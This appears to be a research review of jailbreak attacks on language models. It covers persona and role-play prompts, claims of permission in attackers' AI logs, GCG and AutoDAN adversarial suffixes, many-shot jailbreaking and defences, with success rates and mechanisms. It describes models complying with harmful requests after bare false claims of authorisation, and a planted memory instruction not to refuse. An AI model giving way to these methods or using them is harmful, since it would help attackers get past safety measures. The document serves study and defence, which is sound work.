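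Those numbers may also understate how well DAN still works. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a set of annotated jailbreak dialogues in which role-play was the most frequent technique. Excluding one unusually easy task, the success rate for DAN prompts was 31.8%, higher than for any other combined strategy. However, the remaining tasks included extracting a secret word or a system prompt, so this figure doesn't measure how often models gave harmful help.

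### Personas on open models

Persona prompts from 2023 still work very well on newer open models. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question from Shah and colleagues' data, covering 44 categories of harm, on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The success rate was 65.3% to 88.5%, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of at least 60 percentage points on every model.

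Some questions in the set are openly harmful, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack, but the mild ones are again a problem. One is about tactics for disrupting businesses that harm the environment. An ordinary campaigner could suggest boycotts, while the eco-extremist in the persona prompt suggests sabotage.

When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards the default assistant character, harmful answers became much less common. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from the persona's aims. The experiment is strong evidence that context can make a model's answers harmful, but weaker evidence that context can make it fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. To measure the second effect, researchers need requests that are harmful in any context.

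### Fewer refusals without much more help

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, used such requests and searched for personas that make models refuse less. They began with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films, with names and background removed. In each of 40 rounds, a language model blended some descriptions and rewrote others, and the researchers kept the 35 that led to the lowest refusal rates. They ran the search on 200 prompts and then tested the best persona on other prompts, including those in AdvBench.

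The table shows the AdvBench results. "Persuasion" rewrites the request persuasively, and the harm score is an average from 1 (no harm) to 5.

| Model | Prompt | Refused | Judged harmful | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain request | 98.7% | 4.8% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Persuasion | 59.8% | 48.1% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Persona and persuasion | 0.8% | 68.1% | 3.13 |
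| GPT-4o | Plain request | 99.2% | 3.7% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | Persona | 0.8% | 4.4% | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | Persuasion | 57.7% | 54.6% | 3.30 |
| GPT-4o | Persona and persuasion | 0.8% | 71.2% | 3.14 |

The persona nearly eliminated refusals on both models, but the share of harmful answers rose by less than one percentage point. The models usually avoided the harmful content without openly declining. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak would have given a success rate of about 99%.

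The persona had a larger effect when the request was already persuasive, raising the attack success rate by 20.0 points on GPT-4o-mini and 16.6 on GPT-4o. But the average harm score, which came from the same judge, barely changed on GPT-4o-mini and fell slightly on GPT-4o. The additional successes may therefore have been weak ones, or the judge may have made mistakes. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaks add irrelevant material to answers, which interferes with language model judges. Writing in character could have this effect. But judging errors probably don't explain everything, because combining the persona with requests in transliterated Arabic on GPT-4o raised both the success rate, from 26.9% to 51.0%, and the harm score, from 1.73 to 2.22.

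Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search on GPT-4o-mini, selecting for harmful answers instead of low refusal. On a second test set, the new persona succeeded 45.1% of the time on its own, compared with 28.8% for the low-refusal persona. But unlike the low-refusal persona, it didn't make persuasion more effective. So a persona can weaken refusal while adding little harmful help by itself, and its effect may appear only when it is combined with another attack. Testing any context with only plain harmful requests could miss this effect.

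Even before the search, the most effective of the 35 original characters lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on AdvBench to 47.5%, but GPT-4o's only to 93.7%. Nobody had written these descriptions as attacks, so the GPT-4o-mini result is tentative evidence that an ordinary character can weaken refusal. It is tentative because the most effective of 35 characters isn't typical, characters from novels and films may include villains, and a model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily give more harmful help.

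Defensive prompts partly restored refusals. With the evolved persona in place, a system prompt warning against bad personas raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 48.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 1.3% to 5.0%. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the persona raised the rates to 26.7% and 30.2% respectively, and a template that put safety first raised them to 16.2% and 18.5%. These rates are all far below the roughly 99% seen without the persona. The researchers measured only refusals here, so it's unclear how much harmful help the defences would prevent.

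### How a role, a scene and instructions combine

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated the parts of a role-play prompt. They wrote four prompts that place a harmful request in an academic, military, security-testing or historical setting. Each contains a professional role, a scene around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested every combination of these parts on 457 harmful requests and three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. These are the averages:

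| Text around the request | Harmful help | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Role | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scene | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Role and scene | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Role and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scene and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All of them | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The professional role, fairly close to "you are a chemist", raised harmful help by less than four percentage points on its own. When the prompt already contained a scene, the same role added 31 points. The role, the scene and the instructions raised harmful help by 66 points when combined, though their separate effects add up to only about 22 points. Language models judged the answers without a representative human audit, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are large.

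For benign drift, this means a harmless role may have little effect on a bare request but a large one in a richer context, so a null result with bare requests wouldn't rule out an influence. However, the scene and the instructions were parts of a jailbreak, so the experiment doesn't show that several pieces of harmless text would reinforce one another.

### Whether the model still registers the harm

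Role-play might disguise a harmful request so well that the model processes it as a harmless one. Or the model might still register the harm, but without the refusal that normally follows. To find out, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They averaged the activations for each kind of request and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Call this difference r for plain requests and d for requests inside the role-play prompt. The share of the original difference that survives is

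ρ = (d · r) ÷ (r · r),

where the dot stands for the inner product, which measures how far two directions agree and how large they are. A value of 1 means that the difference is as strong along the original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction.

They calculated ρ at the tokens of the request and at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which the model processes just before it answers. For AdvBench requests that the models refused without role-play but not with it, ρ in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the models still refused with role-play, ρ at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. A second set of requests showed the same pattern. So the harm still affects the activations at the request, but it has much less influence on those at the start of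 the answer.

The high value at the request is less surprising than it looks, because these models process text from left to right and activations at that point can't reflect instructions that come later. The value shows that the role and the scene did not hide the harm, but it can't show how the closing instructions would have changed the model's representation of the request. The comparison was also flawed for two of the three models, because their plain prompts had a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma, the third model, had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

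Interventions provide stronger evidence that the activations at the start of the answer matter. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the output of three heads at the opening markers with their output for the same prompt without the scene. Harmful help fell by 56.2 percentage points over 258 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.6 to 62.6. Making the same replacement in random groups of heads did not reproduce the effect. The researchers had already used most of these requests in earlier stages of the analysis, so the test was not fully independent.

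Another, less selective edit shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards their average without the scene. This also reduced harmful help, but it raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. An edit like this can make a model refuse without restoring its ability to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests.

The evidence favours the second explanation, that role-play weakens the link between registering harm and refusing, but it doesn't yet show how that link works. This fits the evidence in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models can register harm after a long prefill without refusing. If benign drift exists, it could work in the same way, so a model may fulfil a request that it still labels as harmful when asked.

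### Claims of permission in attackers' logs

The experiments above mostly gave the model a role, but real attackers often give themselves one. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Cisco Talos, published an analysis of logs from attackers' use of AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

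Talos found that the attackers usually just claimed "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. The attackers often claimed to own the equipment they targeted, or described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Some also split a project into tasks that looked harmless individually, so claims of permission don't explain every success.

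In one case, an operator wanted to send "account update" messages to millions of addresses. The model objected that many recipients had no account and called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own site. The model accepted this without evidence and reversed its assessment, although the names of the data files pointed to other companies. The operator changed the model's answer with a single factual claim, without using a fictional character.

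Another attacker saved a claim that every target was already approved, along with an instruction not to refuse, in the AI tool's memory. Both became part of the context in all later sessions. This is a real example of earlier context affecting how a model handles a later request, but the context was plainly adversarial.

Claims of permission didn't always work. Some models asked for written authorisation before testing a company's systems, and one agreed only to checks that changed nothing. Another objected to an attacker's tool for overloading websites, but only after building the basic version. Talos gives no success rates, and its logs come only from attackers who carelessly left them behind, so they show that simple claims can work outside the laboratory but can't be used to estimate how often.

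A small controlled test supports this. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports five attack conversations with each of several commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 fulfilled two of the five harmful requests on the first turn, one presented as graduate research and the other as a test of how much traffic a network could withstand. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fulfilled the supposed research request. All three judges gave Claude's two answers the highest score for compliance. Five conversations per model are too few to estimate a rate, but the stated purpose was enough to get these answers without any earlier turns.

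## Adversarial prefixes and suffixes found by search

An adversarial prefix or suffix is a string added before or after a request to make the model more likely to comply. An automated search picks the string's tokens only for this effect, so the string can be meaningless to a reader. A role or a claimed purpose, by contrast, changes the model's answer through its meaning.

An adversarial prefix is part of the user's turn, so the model still generates every token of its answer. Some papers on jailbreaks use "prefix" differently, either for an instruction to begin the answer in a certain way or for the prefilled start of an answer.

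### Asking for an agreeable opening

Telling a model to begin its answer with agreement has a small effect. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried it with 388 harmful requests. The success rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4, and stayed at zero on Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. In a later test by Li and colleagues on six hosted models, the success rate was at most 1.2%.

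The instruction may be more effective as part of a longer prompt. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a template that combines a required opening with rules against refusing. On its own, the template succeeded on 100% of their 50 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28% with GPT-4 Turbo and 0% with Llama-2-7B. These rates are for the whole template, so they don't show how much the required opening contributed.

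### The objective behind GCG

Zou and colleagues also introduced the best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Let x be the request, s the adversarial string and ŷ an agreeable opening that restates the request. GCG looks for the string that minimises

L(s) = −log P(ŷ | x, s),

which is the same as making the opening as probable as possible. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model in a "state" where agreement is its most likely response will probably go on to give the harmful answer.

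Prefilling imposes that state directly by supplying ŷ. GCG also exploits shallow alignment, but it changes only the user's text, so it can fail to make the model produce ŷ.

The opening restates the request so that the answer stays on topic. If the target were a single word of agreement, a string could succeed by making the model agree to something else, such as telling a joke. Similarly, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a GCG string made Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B comply but write about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their average harmfulness score was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success.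 That rule would count such off-topic answers as successes because it measures only whether the model refused.

The opening also doesn't reliably predict whether a jailbreak works. Gemma-7B often refused after an agreeable opening, as it did with prefills, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that GCG sometimes succeeds even when the model never produces the exact target opening. Some of their strings seemed to work like handwritten jailbreaks, for example by getting the model to answer in another language. They suggest that a string may cause the opening, which then leads to compliance, or that the probability of the opening may only indicate how likely the model is to comply. Their evidence doesn't rule out either explanation, and each may be true of different strings.

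### What a search needs to see

GCG needs gradients, which estimate how changing each token would change the loss. Computing them requires access to the model's parameters, called white-box access, so GCG can search directly only on models that the attacker can run.

The search used by Andriushchenko and colleagues needs only token probabilities. It makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that make the model more likely to start its response with an agreeable token. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough to run the search on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Anthropic's API returned no probabilities, so the search couldn't run on Claude.

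They tested their handwritten template alone and with the suffix. For the last column, the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The rates are percentages of 50 requests.

| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Search from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |

The suffix had a large effect on all three models, but it was always used with a template that already encouraged compliance, so the table doesn't show how the suffix would affect a plain request. The template also had to suit the model. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely, and adding a search barely helped. A template written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests by itself and on 100% with the search.

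*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) pursued the same objective as GCG with readable text. The method starts from a "Do Anything Now" role prompt and repeatedly recombines and rewords it to make the agreeable opening more probable. It needs token probabilities but no gradients. On Llama-2-7B, the original role prompt avoided refusal on 2.3% of requests, GCG on 45.4% and AutoDAN on 60.8%. When a second judge checked whether the answer addressed the request, the rates were 3.5%, 43.1% and 65.6%.

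Readability helps a string get past filters. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that rejects text that is much less predictable to a language model than ordinary requests. The filter reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B to zero but did not change AutoDAN's.

Other searches are black-box, meaning they use only the model's answers. PAIR is one example, and TAP extends it by exploring several lines of rewording at once. More access to the model doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. These attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as an email so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. The rates measure whose instructions the agent follows, so they are only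 indirect evidence about refusal.

### Universal and transferable strings

A universal string works on many requests, including ones not used in the search. A transferable string works on models other than the one used to find it. A string that is universal on one model may not work on another.

Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix using 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of these with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B. A string that AutoDAN or GCG finds for one request works less often on other requests. Liu and colleagues tried such strings on the next 20 requests in the test set. On Llama-2-7B, the AutoDAN strings avoided refusal 28.1% of the time and the GCG strings 12.9%.

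Zou and colleagues found suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco that also worked on some commercial models. Without further searching, the best single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5, 34.5% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2. When they counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the rates were 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. The single-suffix rates are fairer to compare with the plain request, which was tried only once. The single suffix raised success over the plain request by 45.6 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred more easily to GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output.

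Andriushchenko and colleagues later transferred a suffix and their template from GPT-4 to six Claude models. The combination succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests with four of the models and on none with Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. Prefilling combined with the same template was judged successful on every request with all six, although the judge wrongly accepted some of Claude 2.1's answers.

Transfer rates also need a baseline. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for one minute per request and tried the resulting strings on other models. Guanaco-7B fulfilled 99.2% of the requests with the strings and 97.3% without them. Mistral-7B fulfilled 24.8% with the strings and 21.2% without them. The strings added less than four percentage points on each of these two models, though a longer search might have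 found better ones.

Most studies put the string after the request, but an earlier conversation comes before it. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared the two positions by running GCG in each on five open models with 100 requests. The prefix succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%), and the suffix succeeded more often on Mistral-7B (94% against 71%). On the other three models, the two positions differed by at most eight points. Text before a request can therefore weaken refusal about as well as text after it, at least when a search has chosen the text. Strings found on other models almost never worked on Llama-2-7B (at most 1%) or Qwen2.5-7B (at most 5%), even when tried in both positions.

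### GCG against simple prefills

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also ran GCG on the 100 requests and three models from their prefilling test, with a separate search for each request. The weakest of their three simple prefills beat GCG by a wide margin on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, GCG did about as well as the plain request, which the models refused more than 93% of the time. Each prefill beat GCG on its own, so the number of tries doesn't explain the result.

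GCG also took far more computing time. Its searches ran for about 64 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while the whole prefill experiment, including generating and judging the answers, took about seven. If an attacker can write the start of the answer, searching for a string that makes the model write it is a poor use of computing power.

The size of GCG's disadvantage is uncertain because Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used their own version, which stopped early when progress stalled. The published GCG success rates they list for Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%, partly because the tests differed. Zou and colleagues got the 88% by testing a universal suffix on the 25 requests used to find it. When they searched for a separate suffix for each request, they succeeded 56% of the time. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also had more success with universal strings, and suggest that a search on one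 request may fit that request too closely.

### Results on newer models

The early success rates are a poor guide to current models. On Llama 3.1 8B, Lian and colleagues measured success rates of 15.7% for GCG, 7.7% for AutoDAN and 1.7% for the plain request. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeds less often on larger open models. It also finds that judging an answer by its first words greatly overstates success compared with having GPT-4o judge the content. In Hofer and colleagues' prompt injection tests, strings found using small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded about 5% of the time.

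Effective strings may exist even when GCG's success rate is low. Lian and colleagues' own search, which accepts any harmful answer with the right meaning instead of aiming for one fixed opening, succeeded on 45% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that improved on more than 30 existing search methods, though the improved methods still need gradients. These results concern what a determined attacker can find, and they don't measure how often unoptimised text would have the same effect.

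### What searched strings imply about ordinary text

Adversarial strings show that text with no apparent bearing on a request can change whether a model refuses it. But finding each one takes a long search. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GCG evaluated 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or up to 256,000 for one string. Its success shows that an effective string exists, but it is almost no evidence of what share of all strings would work. Nobody selects harmless conversations this way, so GCG's success is weak evidence that such a conversation would weaken refusal.

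Failed searches provide a better estimate of what arbitrary text does. PEZ and GBDA are older methods that pursue a similar target but rarely find an effective string. Zou and colleagues' universal strings from these methods succeeded on at most 6% of new requests with Vicuna-7B and 1% with Llama-2-7B. Lian and colleagues compared both with GCG and plain requests on 18 open models. Some of their results, in per cent:

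| Model | Plain request | PEZ | GBDA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 20.5 | 19.9 | 19.1 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 28.3 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 51.7 |
| Koala 13B | 39.8 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| R2D2 7B | 24.5 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 10.5 |
| Average of 18 models | 43.4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 69.8 |

On average, the strings from PEZ and GBDA made almost no difference, while GCG's added 26 points. The PEZ and GBDA strings are an imperfect control, because even a poor search may push a string slightly in the intended direction. All the strings were also short and mostly meaningless, and a long, coherent conversation could have a different effect.

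Individual models differed widely from the average. PEZ and GBDA strings raised the success rate on Koala 13B by 21 to 29 points and lowered it on R2D2 by 19 to 24. R2D2's developers had trained it to refuse requests with adversarial strings attached, which probably explains the drop. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) also reports mixed effects from a search that uses only the model's answers. Its suffixes raised the success rate on Llama-3.2-3B, though the rate stayed below 20%, and meaningful suffixes worked better than meaningless ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, which already complied often, short suffixes tended to lower the rate slightly. Extra text can therefore raise or lower compliance, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

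## Earlier compliance in the conversation

A record of earlier compliance works through its meaning, whereas optimised strings can work even when they are meaningless. If an assistant has already helped with several harmful requests, helping with the next one is a natural continuation. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker writes many fake exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request. In escalation, the attacker moves towards a harmful request over several turns, so the earlier concessions in the context are the model's own. Some attacks fall between the two, inventing a single earlier exchange and then asking the model to go further.

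Anyone can try escalation on a chat website. Inventing earlier assistant turns, like prefilling, usually requires an open-weight model or an API that allows it. Unlike a prefill, invented turns leave the current answer empty, so the model can still refuse from the first token.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used a model without harmlessness training to write hundreds of harmful questions and compliant answers. They shuffled these examples, formatted them as a dialogue and added the real request at the end. Earlier attacks of this kind typically used 8 to 16 examples, but longer contexts made it possible to use hundreds.

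On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 reliably produced violent, deceptive and other harmful content. The share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers.

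A varied set of examples can work even if none of them covers the subject of the real request. When the request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker can therefore write the examples without already having the kind of information they are asking for. This also suggests that the model picks up a general pattern of compliance from the examples, since it has no answer on the same subject to copy.

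### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect grows predictably with the number of examples, n. Averaged over requests, the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer follows

−log P(harmful answer | n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K.

C sets the level at one example, α sets how quickly the value falls as examples accumulate, and K is the floor. (This α is again a new quantity.) If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on log-log axes, where C sets the intercept and α sets the slope.

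As an example with invented values, let C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With 4 examples, the right-hand side is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, so the probability is e^(−4), or about 2%. With 64 examples, it is 8 ÷ 8 = 1, which gives 37%. With 256 examples, it is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, which gives 61%. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-probability. If K were 0.5, the probability could never exceed 61%, however many examples the attacker added.

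P is the probability of one particular answer, word for word, so it differs from the attack success rate. The two are nearly the same for a yes-or-no question, but a long answer has countless possible wordings, so each is very unlikely even when the model is certain to comply. The measure is more sensitive than an ordinary test. If examples raise the probability of an answer from one in a billion to one in a million, the log-probability will show the change, while an ordinary test will record no successes before or after.

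Safety training with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C in this law but did not reduce α. In the illustrative case, doubling C to 16 raises the number of examples needed to reach 37% from 64 to 256. The training therefore made the attack longer but did not prevent it. Anil and colleagues also trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, paired with harmless answers, and again only C changed. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they learned faster from the examples.

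Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, called in-context learning, is one of the main reasons language models are useful. If many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanism, developers may find it hard to prevent without weakening in-context learning. The similar curves only suggest a shared mechanism, though, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same form.

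One change of context can strengthen another or make it nearly redundant. Asking for an agreeable opening in every example made many-shot jailbreaking more effective at all context lengths. An adversarial suffix had a large effect on a request without examples but a much smaller one in a long context.

### Examples as evidence

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, explain the effect with Bayes' rule. They treat the model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode, and each example as evidence about which mode it is in. Let λ be the probability of the harmful mode before any examples. After k examples, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

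log [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ,

where eᵢ is the logarithm of how much more probable example i is in the harmful mode than in the safe one, given the examples before it. An example of compliance has a positive e, and a refusal has a negative one. Safety training lowers λ, so an attacker needs more evidence to overcome it.

As another illustration, suppose λ is 1%, so the log-odds start at −4.6, and each example adds 0.1. The probability of the harmful mode is then 9% after 23 examples, 50% after 46 and 91% after 69. The first few examples barely raise the probability, although each adds as much evidence as the later ones. Under this account, a failed attack may still have brought the model closer to complying.

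The account also explains why varied examples work better than narrow ones, because similar examples add less new evidence. But it doesn't imply the power law by itself. If every example added the same amount of evidence, the negative log-probability would eventually approach its floor exponentially, which is faster than any power law. For a power law, the evidence from each new example would have to shrink as the examples accumulate.

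Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested whether two modes are a reasonable description by collecting activations from Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of examples and fitting models with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. This is fairly weak support for two modes, because the prompts differed in how harmful their examples were, and two kinds of prompt could produce two clusters without any underlying modes.

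If the account is right, a harmless conversation weakens refusal only to the extent that it is more typical of the harmful mode than of the safe one. Most ordinary conversations should then either have no effect or strengthen refusal. This is hard to reconcile with experiments in which harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compare the process to fine-tuning instead. They argue that reading harmful examples shifts the model's activations in approximately the direction that training on those examples would. Their derivation depends on approximations that hold only for small changes, but they also provide more direct evidence by measuring the activations for a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the number of examples rose from one to 16, the activations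 moved progressively from the region of harmful requests to that of harmless ones.

### When more examples do not help

The success rate doesn't always keep rising. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, ran the standard attack on five open models of seven to nine billion parameters, using the 520 AdvBench requests. They gave each request three tries, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers. The columns give the number of examples and the cells the attack success rate in per cent:

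| Model | 0 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 3.1 | 16.2 | 31.9 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.4 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 25.2 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 48.1 | 50.8 | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | – | – |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate peaked at 64 examples. On GLM-4-9B, the first eight examples produced nearly all of the effect. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models make poor use of very long contexts, or that developers have since trained their models against long attacks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

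In the Llama results, 16 examples led the model to fulfil only 16.2% of requests, although 16 examples were enough to move the same model's activations for a harmful request in among those for harmless requests in Chen and colleagues' analysis. The two studies used different examples, but a large shift in activations evidently doesn't guarantee compliance.

Many-shot jailbreaking is now weak against several commercial models. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 10.2% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the HarmBench test set. The examples may explain little of even this success, because about a quarter of HarmBench's requests concern copyright, and most models fulfil those without a jailbreak. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 26.0% of HarmBench requests with no examples.

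Harmful examples in a conversation can also have little effect on a model's other behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) put 100 medical exchanges before each test question, written as if Qwen3.5-9B had given the answers. The answers were all correct in one condition and all subtly harmful in another. Kaplan then measured how often the model declined to expand its own resources or role. The rates in the two conditions differed by 0.9 percentage points, and the analysis ruled out a difference of more than 2.5 points. The model also answered 194 new medical questions after the harmful examples, and none of its answers were harmful.

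After the harmful examples, the model ran out of tokens while reasoning and left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered, compared with none after the correct examples. It also mentioned being tested when reasoning about 75% of the test questions, compared with 39% after the correct examples.

This is good evidence against a large effect in this model, but only when reasoning is on. In the same study, versions of Qwen3.5-9B that Kaplan had fine-tuned on mostly harmful advice looked normal when they reasoned first. With reasoning off, the version trained on 75% harmful advice was 30 points less aligned than one trained only on correct advice. Reasoning could also have hidden an effect of the examples. The examples showed bad advice rather than compliance with requests a model should refuse, so the test isn't a direct counterexample to many-shot jailbreaking.

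### Defences against many-shot jailbreaking

Later work challenges the finding that training changes only the intercept. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. With 48 harmful examples in the prompt, the original model answered appropriately about 55% of the time on one test set, and the fine-tuned model did so 98% of the time. On a test set of attempts to make the model insult the user, the share of appropriate answers rose from about 4% to 98%.

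The slope changed as well. On three of four test sets, adding examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth the slope became shallower, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would return at around 256 examples, about four times as many as fitted in the context they used. They think their training worked better because half of the attacks used made-up labels for the speakers instead of the model's own markers. Anil and colleagues had tested other models and different training data, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Ackerman and Panickssery's result shows that a small model can learn to resist, at least for attacks of this length. The training seems to have made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversations, where two language model judges usually preferred the original model's answers.

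Defences can also add text to the prompt, and their success depends on where the text goes. Anil and colleagues tested two on an attack with 205 examples. Putting examples of refusal before the prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while putting warnings both before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. Chen and colleagues tested placement directly, using one fixed example of a harmful request and its refusal. On HarmBench, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time without this example, 58.0% with it at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the real request.

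In the other tests, a refusal at the very end did not seem to make the model refuse everything or stop it from answering the actual request. The rate of mistaken refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and the score on a mathematics test fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. The exact strength of the attack is unclear, because the paper gives 32 examples in one place and 64 in another for the 63.5% figure. Companies that host their own models could add such a refusal to every request, but people who run open-weight models could leave it out.

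### One invented exchange

An attacker may need only one invented exchange if it closely matches the request. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) call the effect of such an exchange contextual priming, after the psychological finding that one stimulus can influence the response to a later one. In their method, a second model rewrites the harmful request in a milder form, for instance as fiction or academic research, and answers the milder version. The researchers present this exchange to the target model as the earlier conversation, then ask it in a final user turn to go beyond the invented answer.

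One study used HarmBench to test eight models against two versions of an attack that places an invented answer earlier in the conversation. The average success rate was 94.8% when the invented answer was complete and the last turn asked for alternatives, and 89.1% when it was only an outline and the last turn asked for the details. The outline version is more worrying because the attacker supplies less of the answer. Many-shot jailbreaking averaged 6.7% on the same models.

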